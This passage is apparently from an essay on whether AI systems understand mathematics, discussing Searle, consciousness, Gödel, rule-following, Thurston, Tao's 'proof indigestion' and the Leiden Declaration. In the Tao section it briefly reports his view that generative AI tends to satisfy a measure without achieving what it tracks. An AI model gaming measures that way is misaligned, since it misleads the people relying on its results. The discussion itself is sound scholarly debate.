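Searle also argues that formal symbols have no meaning of their own, because someone outside the system has to interpret them, and the same rules often allow several interpretations. For example, in projective geometry, a kind of plane geometry without parallel lines, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If you swap the words "point" and "line" throughout any theorem, you get another theorem. Someone who knew only the rules could not work out which word meant the dots and which the strokes. However, nothing in the geometry depends on which is which, so it is hard to say what geometrical understanding this person would be missing.

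Arithmetic is a harder case. Mathematicians use "the whole numbers" to mean 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else. But the usual axioms, when written in first-order logic, are also true of systems with extra elements larger than all of these, so the axioms alone don't determine which system the symbols refer to. People seem to mean the right one. Philosophers have long argued about how, and it isn't obvious that having a brain explains it. People also use numbers to count apples and measure rooms. An AI system that had never connected "3" with three of anything would lack the part of arithmetic that children learn first.

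The Chinese room argument is therefore less convincing for mathematics than for everyday language. It is weakest for abstract subjects like group theory and keeps most of its force where mathematics is applied to things that people count and measure.

### Consciousness

Many people who follow the Gaussian-integer proof about sums of two squares have a moment when the pieces fall into place. Some philosophers think that moments like this are part of what understanding is. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

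1. To understand some mathematics, one has to grasp it, which is more than believing it and being able to reason with it.
2. Grasping consists, at least partly, in a conscious experience of seeing how things fit together.
3. AI systems have no conscious experiences.

So AI systems don't understand mathematics.

Bourget (2015) argues in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* that grasping is a matter of experience. His example is a person with no colour vision, who may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping that they are. The inferential theory holds that this person's belief fails to play some role it should play in reasoning, but Bourget finds it more plausible that the person lacks a kind of conscious experience, as the phenomenal theory holds. In *Why Mary left her room*, M. M. McSweeney accepts his arguments and goes further, treating knowledge and this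 experiential kind of grasping as separate aims of inquiry. She notes that people often fail to act on what they believe until they experience it in some way. If she is right, a machine without experience might achieve all the knowledge in mathematics without grasping any of it in this sense.

Some mathematical examples work in a similar way to the tomato example. Adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. You can prove this with algebra, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, so the gap between one square and the next is always the next odd number. Or you can picture one dot, put three dots round it in an L shape to make a two-by-two square, then add five more to make a three-by-three square, and so on. Many people who have checked the algebra feel that they see why it works only when they picture the dots.

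Chen and colleagues, in their review of machine understanding, report that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, but some recent ones think the conscious experience of imagining is essential. In the review's example, reading that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth gives some understanding of the fact, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to add something. Chen and colleagues leave open whether it deepens the same understanding or gives a different kind, which might be out of reach for beings that aren't conscious.

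The best reply, at least for mathematics, comes from the philosopher Xingming Hu. He argues that someone grasps a proposition if they process it in a way that lets them reason about what would be true in relevant alternative cases. Experiences can help with this but are not necessary. The picture of the dots fits his account well, because someone who has it in mind can say what happens with even numbers instead. If they start with two dots side by side and add L shapes of four, six and eight dots, they get rectangles, so 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 4 × 5. If another person, or a machine, could answer such questions just as easily without picturing anything, it is hard to see what they would have failed to grasp about the sums.

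The feeling of understanding is also unreliable, as Chen and colleagues point out. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Readers who felt that the proof had shown them why the theorem was true were wrong, although Kempe's method can be used to prove that five colours are enough. A defender of the consciousness argument can reply that the experience is necessary for understanding but was never meant to be sufficient.

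An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also casts doubt on that reply. You ask someone for the sum of 5 and 7, and she says 12, but her experience was of hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" If this happened every time, and she still always gave the right answers and could explain them, most people would say that she understood addition and had very odd experiences. Her understanding seems to come from whatever leads her to the answer, and to have little to do with the experience.

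Experience may still matter as a cause of understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person might have to experience love to form an adequate mental model of it. In that case, the understanding would be the model, and the experience would only be the way to form it. Similarly, perhaps people need to picture dots to understand sums of odd numbers, but a machine could conceivably acquire the same model in another way.

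The premise that AI systems have no experiences is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument should therefore conclude that we don't know whether AI systems understand mathematics, unless they have another reason to be confident that the systems aren't conscious.

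The claim that understanding requires experience is most plausible when the thing to be understood is itself an experience, such as another person's grief. It is much less plausible for mathematics, whose objects are not experiences. Understanding without experience may still be worth less than understanding with it, but that is a separate question about value.

### Gödel's theorem and human insight

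The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that the mind is not a machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Judging whether they are right requires knowing exactly what the theorem says.

A formal system is a logical language together with axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Let F be a formal system that meets three conditions:

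- It is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A computer program could list its axioms and check its proofs.
- It can prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

Then there is a statement G about whole numbers such that F proves neither G nor the negation of G. (Gödel's 1931 version needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency for the part about the negation. J. B. Rosser removed it in 1936.)

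Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that the claim that F proves some statement becomes the claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. He then constructed G so that F can prove it equivalent to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of G in F. If F proved G, some number would be the code of that proof. F could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists.

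Lucas and Penrose build on that last step. In outline:

1. Suppose that some algorithm could produce exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can establish. Then there is a formal system F that proves exactly those truths.
2. F cannot prove its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.

So she can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition. No algorithm can match her.

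The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To establish G itself, the mathematician also has to establish that F is consistent. She may have good reasons to think that a simple system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent. But this F is supposed to match everything she can establish in arithmetic. Nobody has written such a system down, and if someone did, it would probably be too complicated for her to tell whether it contained a contradiction.

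Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sharpens the reply. A consistent system of this kind (with slightly more arithmetic) can't prove its own consistency, which can be written as a statement about whole numbers. Suppose F matches the mathematician. If she could establish that F is consistent, then F could prove it too, and so F would be inconsistent. So if she is equivalent to a consistent algorithm, she can't establish that the algorithm is consistent. Lucas and Penrose's argument depends on her being able to, but neither theorem shows that she is. In 1951 Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that the mind can never solve.

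Mathematicians have also been wrong about whether their axioms are consistent. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from axioms that he regarded as laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose's supporters can say that such errors are temporary, and that what matters is what mathematicians would accept after correcting them. But then the argument requires someone to establish that this idealised body of mathematics is consistent, which is no easier.

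Even if the argument worked, it would show only that people can establish some things that a given algorithm can't, not that algorithms understand nothing. Penrose gets closer to that conclusion by bringing in consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies that computation can account for it, partly because of Gödel's theorem and partly because of the Chinese room, so his case depends on the two arguments already discussed.

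The argument from Gödel's theorem has little bearing on the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026. A program that tried every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually find a proof of any statement that has one, including the Riemann hypothesis if it is provable in Lean. The search would take absurdly long, but Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent it from succeeding.

### Rule-following and justification

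Suppose a child has only ever added numbers whose total was below some enormous number. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that the philosopher Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, called "quus", which gives the same results as addition up to a certain point and different ones after it. Her past answers don't show which of the two she has learned.

The philosophers Fenner Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply this puzzle to AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

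1. A language model learns from finitely many examples, and any finite set of examples fits many different patterns.
2. So however well a model has done up to now, it may have picked up a concept that differs from ours in some case that nobody has tested.
3. With language models this is a live possibility, because we already know that they sometimes respond in strange and unpredictable ways.
4. Properly mathematical justification can't rest on its merely being very probable that nothing of the kind has happened.

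They conclude that a language model's proof can't give properly mathematical justification, even if models become arbitrarily reliable. One of their examples is a model for which 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5.

Tanswell and Berg's argument is mainly about justification and only indirectly about understanding. They ask what entitles mathematicians to believe a theorem, and they accept that a model's track record could make a theorem almost certain. They compare this with the Miller–Rabin test, a quick check of whether a large number is prime. A number that isn't prime has at most a 1/4 chance of passing one round, so its chance of passing fifty independent rounds is at most 1 in 4⁵⁰, or less than 1 in 10³⁰. Relying on that result is probably safer than relying on a long proof in a journal. Yet mathematicians don't count passing the test as a proof that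 the number is prime, so they must want more from a proof than reliability.

An obvious objection is that people also learn to add from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience has shown deviant concepts among them to be rare and easy to correct, whereas models are more like an alien intelligence. This reply is sensible, but it makes their conclusion depend more on how reliable models are than they suggest. They worry about models and not people partly because models have behaved oddly. If models went for years without doing so, that reason would lose its force. The difference in biology would remain, but it seems to be a reason for initial caution that enough experience could outweigh.

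People can also check a model's proof, and Tanswell and Berg agree in principle that a properly checked proof is a proof, whoever wrote it. But they doubt that the checking will be good enough. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the thinking and a person watches for its mistakes, like the driver of a car on autopilot. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and the rarer the errors get, the harder it is. Mathematicians also know where other mathematicians tend to go wrong, whereas a model could make a mistake, in fluent and confident prose, in a routine passage that any competent author would get right.

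The strongest reply is to let a proof assistant do the checking. Tanswell and Berg object that a language model translating an ordinary proof into formal language might add an extra assumption or prove a slightly different theorem, and that the proof assistant would still accept the result.

That is a real danger when nobody reads the translated theorem, but a much smaller one when people do, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. They only had to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, which is far less work than reading the proof. After that, the model's concepts make no difference, because Lean would reject any line that relied on an error such as 2 + 2 = 5. Anyone who still denies that the result has mathematical justification must object to relying on computers at all. Philosophers have debated that objection since 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer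 to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. Most mathematicians now accept that proof.

The worry is more serious when a result has no complete formal proof, as is the case for more than half of the results that OpenAI published in October 2026. For those results, mathematicians have to rely on the kind of reading that Tanswell and Berg describe.

The argument about deviant concepts is relevant to understanding because a model that had learned quus instead of addition would not understand addition, however many sums it had got right. But the possibility that a model has learned quus doesn't show that any model has.

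Tanswell and Berg also discuss a more direct argument. If Hamami and Morris are right that a written proof is a report of planned activity, then a language model that writes "we need to show" is imitating such a report, since it had no plan. Tanswell and Berg have some sympathy with this argument, but they warn against changing the rules so that only people could ever count as doing mathematics. They add that it is controversial whether AI systems can have intentions. Whether a model plans its proofs is also partly an empirical question, which studying the model's internals may help to answer.

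### If AI systems understand nothing

If the Chinese room argument and the argument from consciousness are sound, AI systems do not understand mathematics at all, and it would be pointless to ask whether they understand it better than mathematicians do. Searle says of his car and his adding machine that, when it comes to understanding, "they are not in that line of business". People would understand mathematics better than AI systems only in the sense that they understand it better than a rock does.

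Even if AI systems do not understand mathematics, it would still make sense to compare their results with people's. AI systems could prove more theorems, make fewer mistakes and spend less money on each proof, just as a calculator can outperform an accountant at long division without understanding it.

Even if AI systems do not understand mathematics, they could still help people understand it. Readers learn from textbooks, which understand nothing, and Astra's versions of the two guarantees could help Moshkovitz in the same way. The view would change how one describes a proof that no person has understood yet. If machines can understand mathematics, they may already understand a theorem well by the time people start to study its proof. Otherwise, most of the results that OpenAI released in October were mathematics that nobody understood, at least for a while.

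## The view that mathematics exists for human understanding

Even if every argument against machine understanding fails, many mathematicians would still think that a proof no human has understood leaves most of the work undone, because they think the point of mathematics is for people to understand it. Avigad opens *Mathematical Understanding* with the best-known statement of this view, from William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". This view is compatible with the ability account.

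### Thurston and his successors

Thurston, a geometer, was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted mathematicians to distinguish more clearly between speculation and proof. They had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a great insight that came with "beautiful but insufficient hints" of a proof. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote Thurston often forget that he was defending himself.

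He thought Jaffe and Quinn were measuring progress in theorems, and he had learned what is wrong with that from his first subject, foliations. (A foliation divides a space into layers, like the pages of a book.) As a young man he proved one major theorem about foliations after another and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped studying it. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He didn't think the interesting questions had run out. He partly blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and partly blamed a system in which people need credit for theorems. He had supposed other mathematicians wanted answers, but he came to think they wanted even more to understand the subject for themselves.

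When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he worked differently. He wrote course notes that tried to convey how he really thought, sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and gave many talks. He found that some parts of his main proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while the reverse was true of other parts.

The derivative illustrates what mathematicians can convey besides theorems. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, which follows from the rule that the derivative of x² is 2x. You can also think of 6 as the slope of the line that touches the curve at that point, or as the speed after 3 seconds of something that travels x² metres in x seconds. It is also the number that makes 9 + 6(x − 3) the best straight-line approximation to x² near 3, which gives 9.06 for 3.01² (the exact value is 9.0601). Thurston lists seven ways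 of thinking about derivatives, adds a forbidding one that he numbers 37, and says there is no reason for the list ever to stop. He warns that the differences between them start to disappear when the ideas are turned into precise formal definitions. A library of formal proofs could therefore contain every theorem about derivatives and leave out most of the ways people think about them.

Thurston wanted mathematicians to write clearer proofs so that mistakes would be easier to find, and he expected that formalising mathematics by computer would help simplify it. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, goes further in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He argues that people understand mathematics better by formalising it, and that this understanding is the content of what they produce. This fits Thurston's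 view as long as people write the formal proofs, but if an AI system writes them, no person learns anything from the writing.

Thurston's view now has something close to official support. In June 2026 sixteen researchers, mostly mathematicians, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which more than 2,600 people have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The values they want to protect include proofs that give people an understanding of why theorems are true, as well as the highest degree of certainty, and the understanding and judgement that mathematics produces in communities of mathematicians. They suggest that mathematical organisations and research funders might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. But they write that there are many reasons to do mathematics, including practical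 ones, so signatories need not believe that human understanding is the purpose of the whole subject.

Some supporters of the Leiden Declaration do hold that mathematics exists for human understanding. Peter Scholze, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, said in an endorsement that appears in Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". He concluded that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human researchers. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Michael Harris (2026), a number theorist who helped write the declaration, likewise calls expanding human understanding the "primary goal" of mathematics.

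In "Knowledge Collapse", a Boston Review essay, Harris explains why mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote. Computer calculations had already confirmed it well enough for any commercial purpose. But if the primes had turned out to follow an unexpected pattern, mathematicians would have wanted to know why, and if they follow none, there is a reason for that too. Harris suggests that such reasons are the tokens of mathematical understanding, and that they count as mathematics only if people are free to share them.

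### Tao on what solving a problem is for

Mathematicians have given much of their credit for solving problems, which is odd if understanding was the goal all along. Terence Tao offers an explanation in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. He asks readers to assume that AI systems will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then to consider what mathematicians want from their subject. His partial list includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training young mathematicians, sustaining a community and creating things of lasting beauty.

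In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. Mathematicians often had to invent a technique to solve a hard problem. A community formed around the technique, students learned it, and it turned out to have applications. A solved problem was therefore a good sign that mathematics was advancing in other ways, and nobody had to say which goal mattered most.

Tao expects this to change because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A school that judges its teachers only by exam results may get better results and worse-educated pupils. He gives two reasons why AI is particularly likely to have this effect. Generative AI is built to produce output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding ways to satisfy a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. And AI companies profit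 from achievements that are easy to quote, such as solutions to famous problems.

The first of these reasons applies less to proofs in Lean, since a proof that only looks right won't compile. But even a correct proof can be a poor sign of progress in other ways. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Ashish Srivastava (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas that made the real proof important. Those ideas concern modularity, a deep connection between certain equations and certain very symmetrical functions.

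Tao then tries to state what mathematicians want from problem solving. He begins with "solve as many unsolved problems as possible" and revises this goal whenever he finds an unwelcome way to meet it. The first version fails even without AI, because people can produce any number of wrong solutions. Every mathematician with a public email address gets supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So someone has to verify each proof. But even the person who prompted the AI system may not understand a verified proof, and neither may anyone else, so someone also has to explain it clearly.

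Tao finds that AI-written proofs have almost perfect grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas. He expects this to improve, but he also thinks a proof can be too polished. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves a trace, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that shows readers where to slow down. He includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and in time he sought them out. Tao (2025) had already written on the Lean community's discussion forum that people gain skill from failed attempts at a proof, and that some of this benefit reaches readers through their writing. An AI system could presumably learn to mark the steps it had trouble with, so this complaint about polish may not last.

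Even a clear proof does little for its field if nobody studies or uses it. Tao therefore adds a fourth stage, in which other mathematicians digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Authors and their tools can encourage this, but they can't do it for other mathematicians.

Tao calls the fifth stage canonicalization. In this stage, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to related results and teach it to students. The concept of a group went through something like this. Thurston notes that the word "group" replaced a phrase that began "a system of substitutions satisfying" and went on to list the conditions. Tao thinks canonicalization is the slowest stage and the most valuable. Many applications become feasible only after it, and today's AI systems learned their mathematics from its results.

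Because AI speeds up the early stages more than the later ones, Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can explain, referee and absorb them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think this has already begun. OpenAI released its October results as 722 manuscripts, which DeMillo and Lipton call industrial pollution because readers have limited attention and large numbers of unread papers make the good ones harder to find. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, argues in economic terms that if correct proofs cost almost nothing, the scarce resource is a community's shared understanding of why a result matters and how to take it further.

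Tao also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if it has passed formal verification. By that standard, most of OpenAI's October results were incomplete when they appeared, although many were certainly true. The talk is only a measure of understanding, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. A speaker could rehearse with an AI system and understand less than the audience supposes, though experts would probably discover this by asking questions.

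### Proofs that people can follow and share

Tao treats verifying a proof and understanding it as separate stages. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that they are harder to separate. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, you can go back and check a proof all by yourself.
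2. You can do this only if the proof is intelligible to you, and a proof can convince a whole community only if its members can share it.
3. A formal proof that no one can follow is neither intelligible nor shareable in this sense.

So a formal proof of this kind doesn't justify belief in the way proofs traditionally have. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, makes a similar point about himself in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), another post on Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that people have verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He says that, as a methodological sceptic, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

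Mathematicians routinely appeal to authority. De Toffoli and Duede accept this, and Thurston describes learning as a graduate student that he could cite theorems without reading the papers that proved them. De Toffoli and Duede care that a mathematician could go back and check. But someone could also, in principle, check a formal proof by hand, since every step follows a stated rule. This might take several lifetimes, but checking everything a modern theorem depends on could also take a very long time. Ordinary proofs are still much easier to check in practice, because a reader who understands one can see which steps need attention and pass quickly over the rest.

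The argument also supports less than Thurston wanted. Someone who has checked the school-algebra proof about sums of two squares has her own reasons to believe the theorem, but she may not understand why the 2abcd term appears. If every proof were like that, people could check all of mathematics for themselves and still lack most of what Thurston meant by understanding.

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh treats communication as part of mathematics. He borrows a definition from Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh, who called mathematics "the study of mental objects with reproducible properties". The idea of a right angle is reproducible because a person may forget it but is unlikely to remember it slightly wrong, whereas a story changes a little each time someone retells it. Venkatesh admits that the definition is imperfect. For example,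 music and poetry are also partly reproducible, and the definition doesn't do justice to written calculation. He likes it because it treats mathematics as something people do together.

Groups show why the choice of what to communicate matters. A theorem-proving program called OTTER helped to show that a single law is enough to define a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Here the raised −1 marks an element's inverse, the element that undoes it. It is easy to check that every group obeys this law. In a group, multiplying by z · z⁻¹ changes nothing, and the inverse of u · y is y⁻¹ · u⁻¹. So the part in the outer brackets is y · y⁻¹ · u⁻¹ · x, which simplifies to u⁻¹ · x. The inverse of that is x⁻¹ · u, and x · x⁻¹ · u = u.

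Surprisingly, anything that obeys the law is a group. OTTER's proof of this is about thirty lines long, and Venkatesh prints the first three and asks whether the reader can work out how to get from each to the next. He says he could never use the law as the definition of a group in his course. It describes exactly the same objects as the usual definition, so if mathematics were only about what follows from what, there would be little reason to prefer one to the other. People prefer the usual definition because they can learn it, remember it and think with it.

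### As a definition of mathematics

"Mathematics is for human understanding" could be a definition of mathematics, a description of what mathematicians do or a claim about what is valuable. Thurston suggests defining mathematics as the smallest subject that includes the whole numbers, ordinary geometry and whatever mathematicians study, and mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". The definition is deliberately circular because he thinks the subject changes as people's thinking does. Srivastava writes more emphatically that seeing why a statement is true, judging whether it matters and fitting it into a structure that others can use are "what mathematics is", not tasks left over for better software.

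A definition does not settle the matter, because someone else can choose a different one. Without the word "human", Thurston's definition would count anything that advances mathematical understanding as a mathematician, including an AI system. The original definition gives no reason to care more about the narrower subject. Mathematicians could reserve the name "mathematics" for the human subject, but AI systems would then be producing theorems and proofs in a neighbouring subject, and people could still ask which mattered more.

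Davis and Hersh's definition may not exclude machines. Two copies of a language model can share an idea more exactly than two people can. Whether the model's ideas are "mental objects" depends on the arguments about symbols and consciousness, which the definition doesn't resolve. Venkatesh's view that "mental" refers to human minds is his own interpretation of the word.

A defender can reply that some activities are rightly limited to people. A cannon could send a javelin much further than any athlete, but that wouldn't make it a better javelin thrower, because the event is meant to show what people can do. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about the point of the activity, and the definition merely records that claim. Srivastava is also wary of such comparisons. He says a game of chess has no content beyond itself, whereas a theorem's content extends beyond the person who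 proved it.

Defining mathematics by communication raises another difficulty. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss's in number theory. Venkatesh recounts that mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, when they found it was essentially valid. It would be strange to say that the proof only became mathematics then. Venkatesh can avoid saying so, because he requires only that mathematics be communicable. But an AI system's proof that nobody has read may also be communicable, and if so, it is already mathematics by his definition.

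### As a description of what mathematicians do

The standard evidence that mathematicians want understanding is their reaction to Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Thurston thought that the people who objected to the proof wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few of them doubted that it was. Srivastava points out that people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough. The mathematician Emily Riehl said on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* that mathematicians would not be satisfied with an oracle that only told them which theorems were true. Harris reports that the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten of his department's grant proposals from one year, although that may show only what applicants think funders like to read.

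Jaffe and Quinn were not convinced. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they thought that Thurston, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, might reach a satisfactory understanding through informal channels, but that he should be careful about assuming that others could do the same. They also remarked that the phrasing of a question can influence its answer. Thurston had asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, and had admitted that this was a leading question.

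*As Thurston Says*, by Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, compares Thurston's essay, which philosophers and educators have cited hundreds of times, with the testimony of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe a very different practice. Thomas Hales may be an example. In 1998 he used large computer calculations to complete a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack equal spheres. The referees gave up before they finished checking it. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, and when it succeeded he said that the referees' opinion about the proof's correctness no longer mattered.

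The *Annals of Mathematics*, which published Hales's original proof, took a middle course on computer-assisted proofs. Under its policy, described in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), referees check the human part of such a proof in the traditional way. The computer part has to be "surveyable", meaning that an interested person can readily check that the code does essentially what its authors claim. The editors wanted people to be able to read the argument but didn't require anyone to follow every case. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) claims more generally that mathematicians have begun to accept theorems without full human comprehension of the proofs.

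That claim looks right, and it is a problem for an argument that DeMillo and Lipton made with Alan Perlis in 1979 and have now revived. They hold that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read, criticise and generalise it and use it in their work. Yet mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis as proved before almost any of this had happened. The process was still social, because experts had to agree that the formal statement was the right one and many people ran the checks, but none of them needed to understand the proof.

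Thurston's complaint is perhaps the best evidence against the descriptive reading. He wrote that mathematicians put too much emphasis on credit for theorems, and he would have had no reason to write this if they had been rewarding understanding. His followers can reply with Tao's explanation that solved problems used to be a good sign of understanding, so mathematicians could reward solutions even though they wanted understanding.

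This is plausible, but Tao's explanation weakens the historical evidence for Thurston's view. If theorems and understanding always arrived together, past behaviour can't show which of them mathematicians wanted. Someone who wanted only theorems would also have encouraged understanding, because it led to more theorems. Cases where people got a theorem without an explanation are more informative. Mathematicians have mostly accepted these theorems and kept looking for explanations, which suggests that they want both, not that a theorem was worthless to them until someone explained it.

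### As a claim about value

The view could also be right about what is valuable even if it describes mathematicians' behaviour badly, because they might have been rewarding the wrong thing. Thurston made his values clearer in a later answer on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer each other's questions. *On the purpose of doing mathematics* (Carr, 2011) quotes him as writing that you need to contribute to humanity and the well-being of the world, rather than to mathematics. He doubted that even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered for what it stated. *Thurston's Paean* quotes the part of the answer where he says that such theorems matter because the challenge of proving them leads people to understand more, and that the world does not have too much clarity and understanding.

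This and some other arguments for human understanding make it sound like a means to something else. Tao values canonicalization partly because applications depend on it. Srivastava compares a result that nobody understands to a sealed box, because anyone who wants to use a theorem has to know what its conditions and conclusion mean and when the conditions hold.

If human understanding is only a means, AI systems might digest and apply each other's theorems, and people would then get many of the benefits without the understanding. Srivastava's argument shows that someone has to understand what a theorem states, but an engineer can do this without understanding the proof. Unexplained results did harm in the decline of foliation theory, but part of that harm was the loss of discoveries a more active field would have made. AI systems would not leave a field because its papers were discouraging.

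Thurston has a good answer to part of this. He wanted people to think more clearly, and a machine can't do that for them, however well it understands mathematics, just as a teacher can't understand fractions for her pupil. This answer doesn't imply that people understand mathematics better than machines do, or that machines don't understand it at all.

Understanding mathematics might also be valuable in itself. Thurston writes of a "real joy" in learning ways of thinking that organise and simplify, which he says people can feel when rediscovering old mathematics as well as when discovering something new. If so, a student gains something by working through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, even though millions of people have understood it before her. Her gain does not depend on whether a machine understands it too.

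Critics could answer that this makes mathematics valuable in the way gardening is, which is a good reason to let people do it but perhaps not to employ thousands of them. They might also say that ranking human understanding above a machine's because it is human favours one's own species. A defender of Thurston's view can reply that a society may reasonably pay for its members to understand things, as it does with schools. But that gives people with other aims no reason to wait for human understanding before using a result. If an unexplained theorem led to a better drug, Tao's rule would protect the referees' time, but a patient who needed the drug would not care whether anyone could give a talk on the proof.

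## The view that machine understanding could matter as much or more

If a student gains something by working through Euclid's proof, even though many people have understood it before her, then a machine that understands the proof may gain something too. Some people argue instead that mathematics was never for anyone's understanding, since its theorems would be true even if nobody existed, so it doesn't matter whether people can follow what machines discover. People often combine the two arguments, but only the first gives any value to a machine's understanding.

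### The objectivity argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Autonomization of Mathematics*, Ripoll (2026) separates mathematics from the mathematician. The number 65 was a sum of two squares in two ways before Diophantus noticed, and it would have been if nobody ever had. Theorems are true whoever proves them, whereas what a mathematician can do depends on her education, her memory and the period she lives in. Ripoll thinks mathematics has been moving away from human experience for a long time. Mathematicians once regarded negative numbers, complex numbers and non-Euclidean geometries almost as fictions, but came to accept them because their rules were coherent, and the resulting mathematics suits machines. He suggests that AI may threaten only mathematicians' picture of themselves as the privileged interpreters of mathematics, though he leaves open whether machines can create new conceptual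 frameworks as Riemann and Grothendieck did.

The argument that people draw from this is short:

1. Whether a mathematical statement is true does not depend on who finds out.
2. Mathematics makes progress when someone or something finds out more truths.

So mathematics can make progress without people understanding any of the new results.

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has expressed a similar view for almost twenty years. In *Opinion 84* (2007), he advised his colleagues to stop trying to follow every line of a proof and to settle for "meta-understanding", which means understanding the algorithm that produced the proof, or even the algorithm that produced that algorithm. People already do this in simple cases. When a computer reports that a 200-digit number isn't prime, mathematicians don't ask to see the long multiplication. In *Opinion 182* (2022), Zeilberger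 attacked an essay by Avigad and declared that the goal of mathematics is knowledge, not understanding. In *Opinion 196* (2026), he hoped that computers would refuse to waste their time on statements that interest people.

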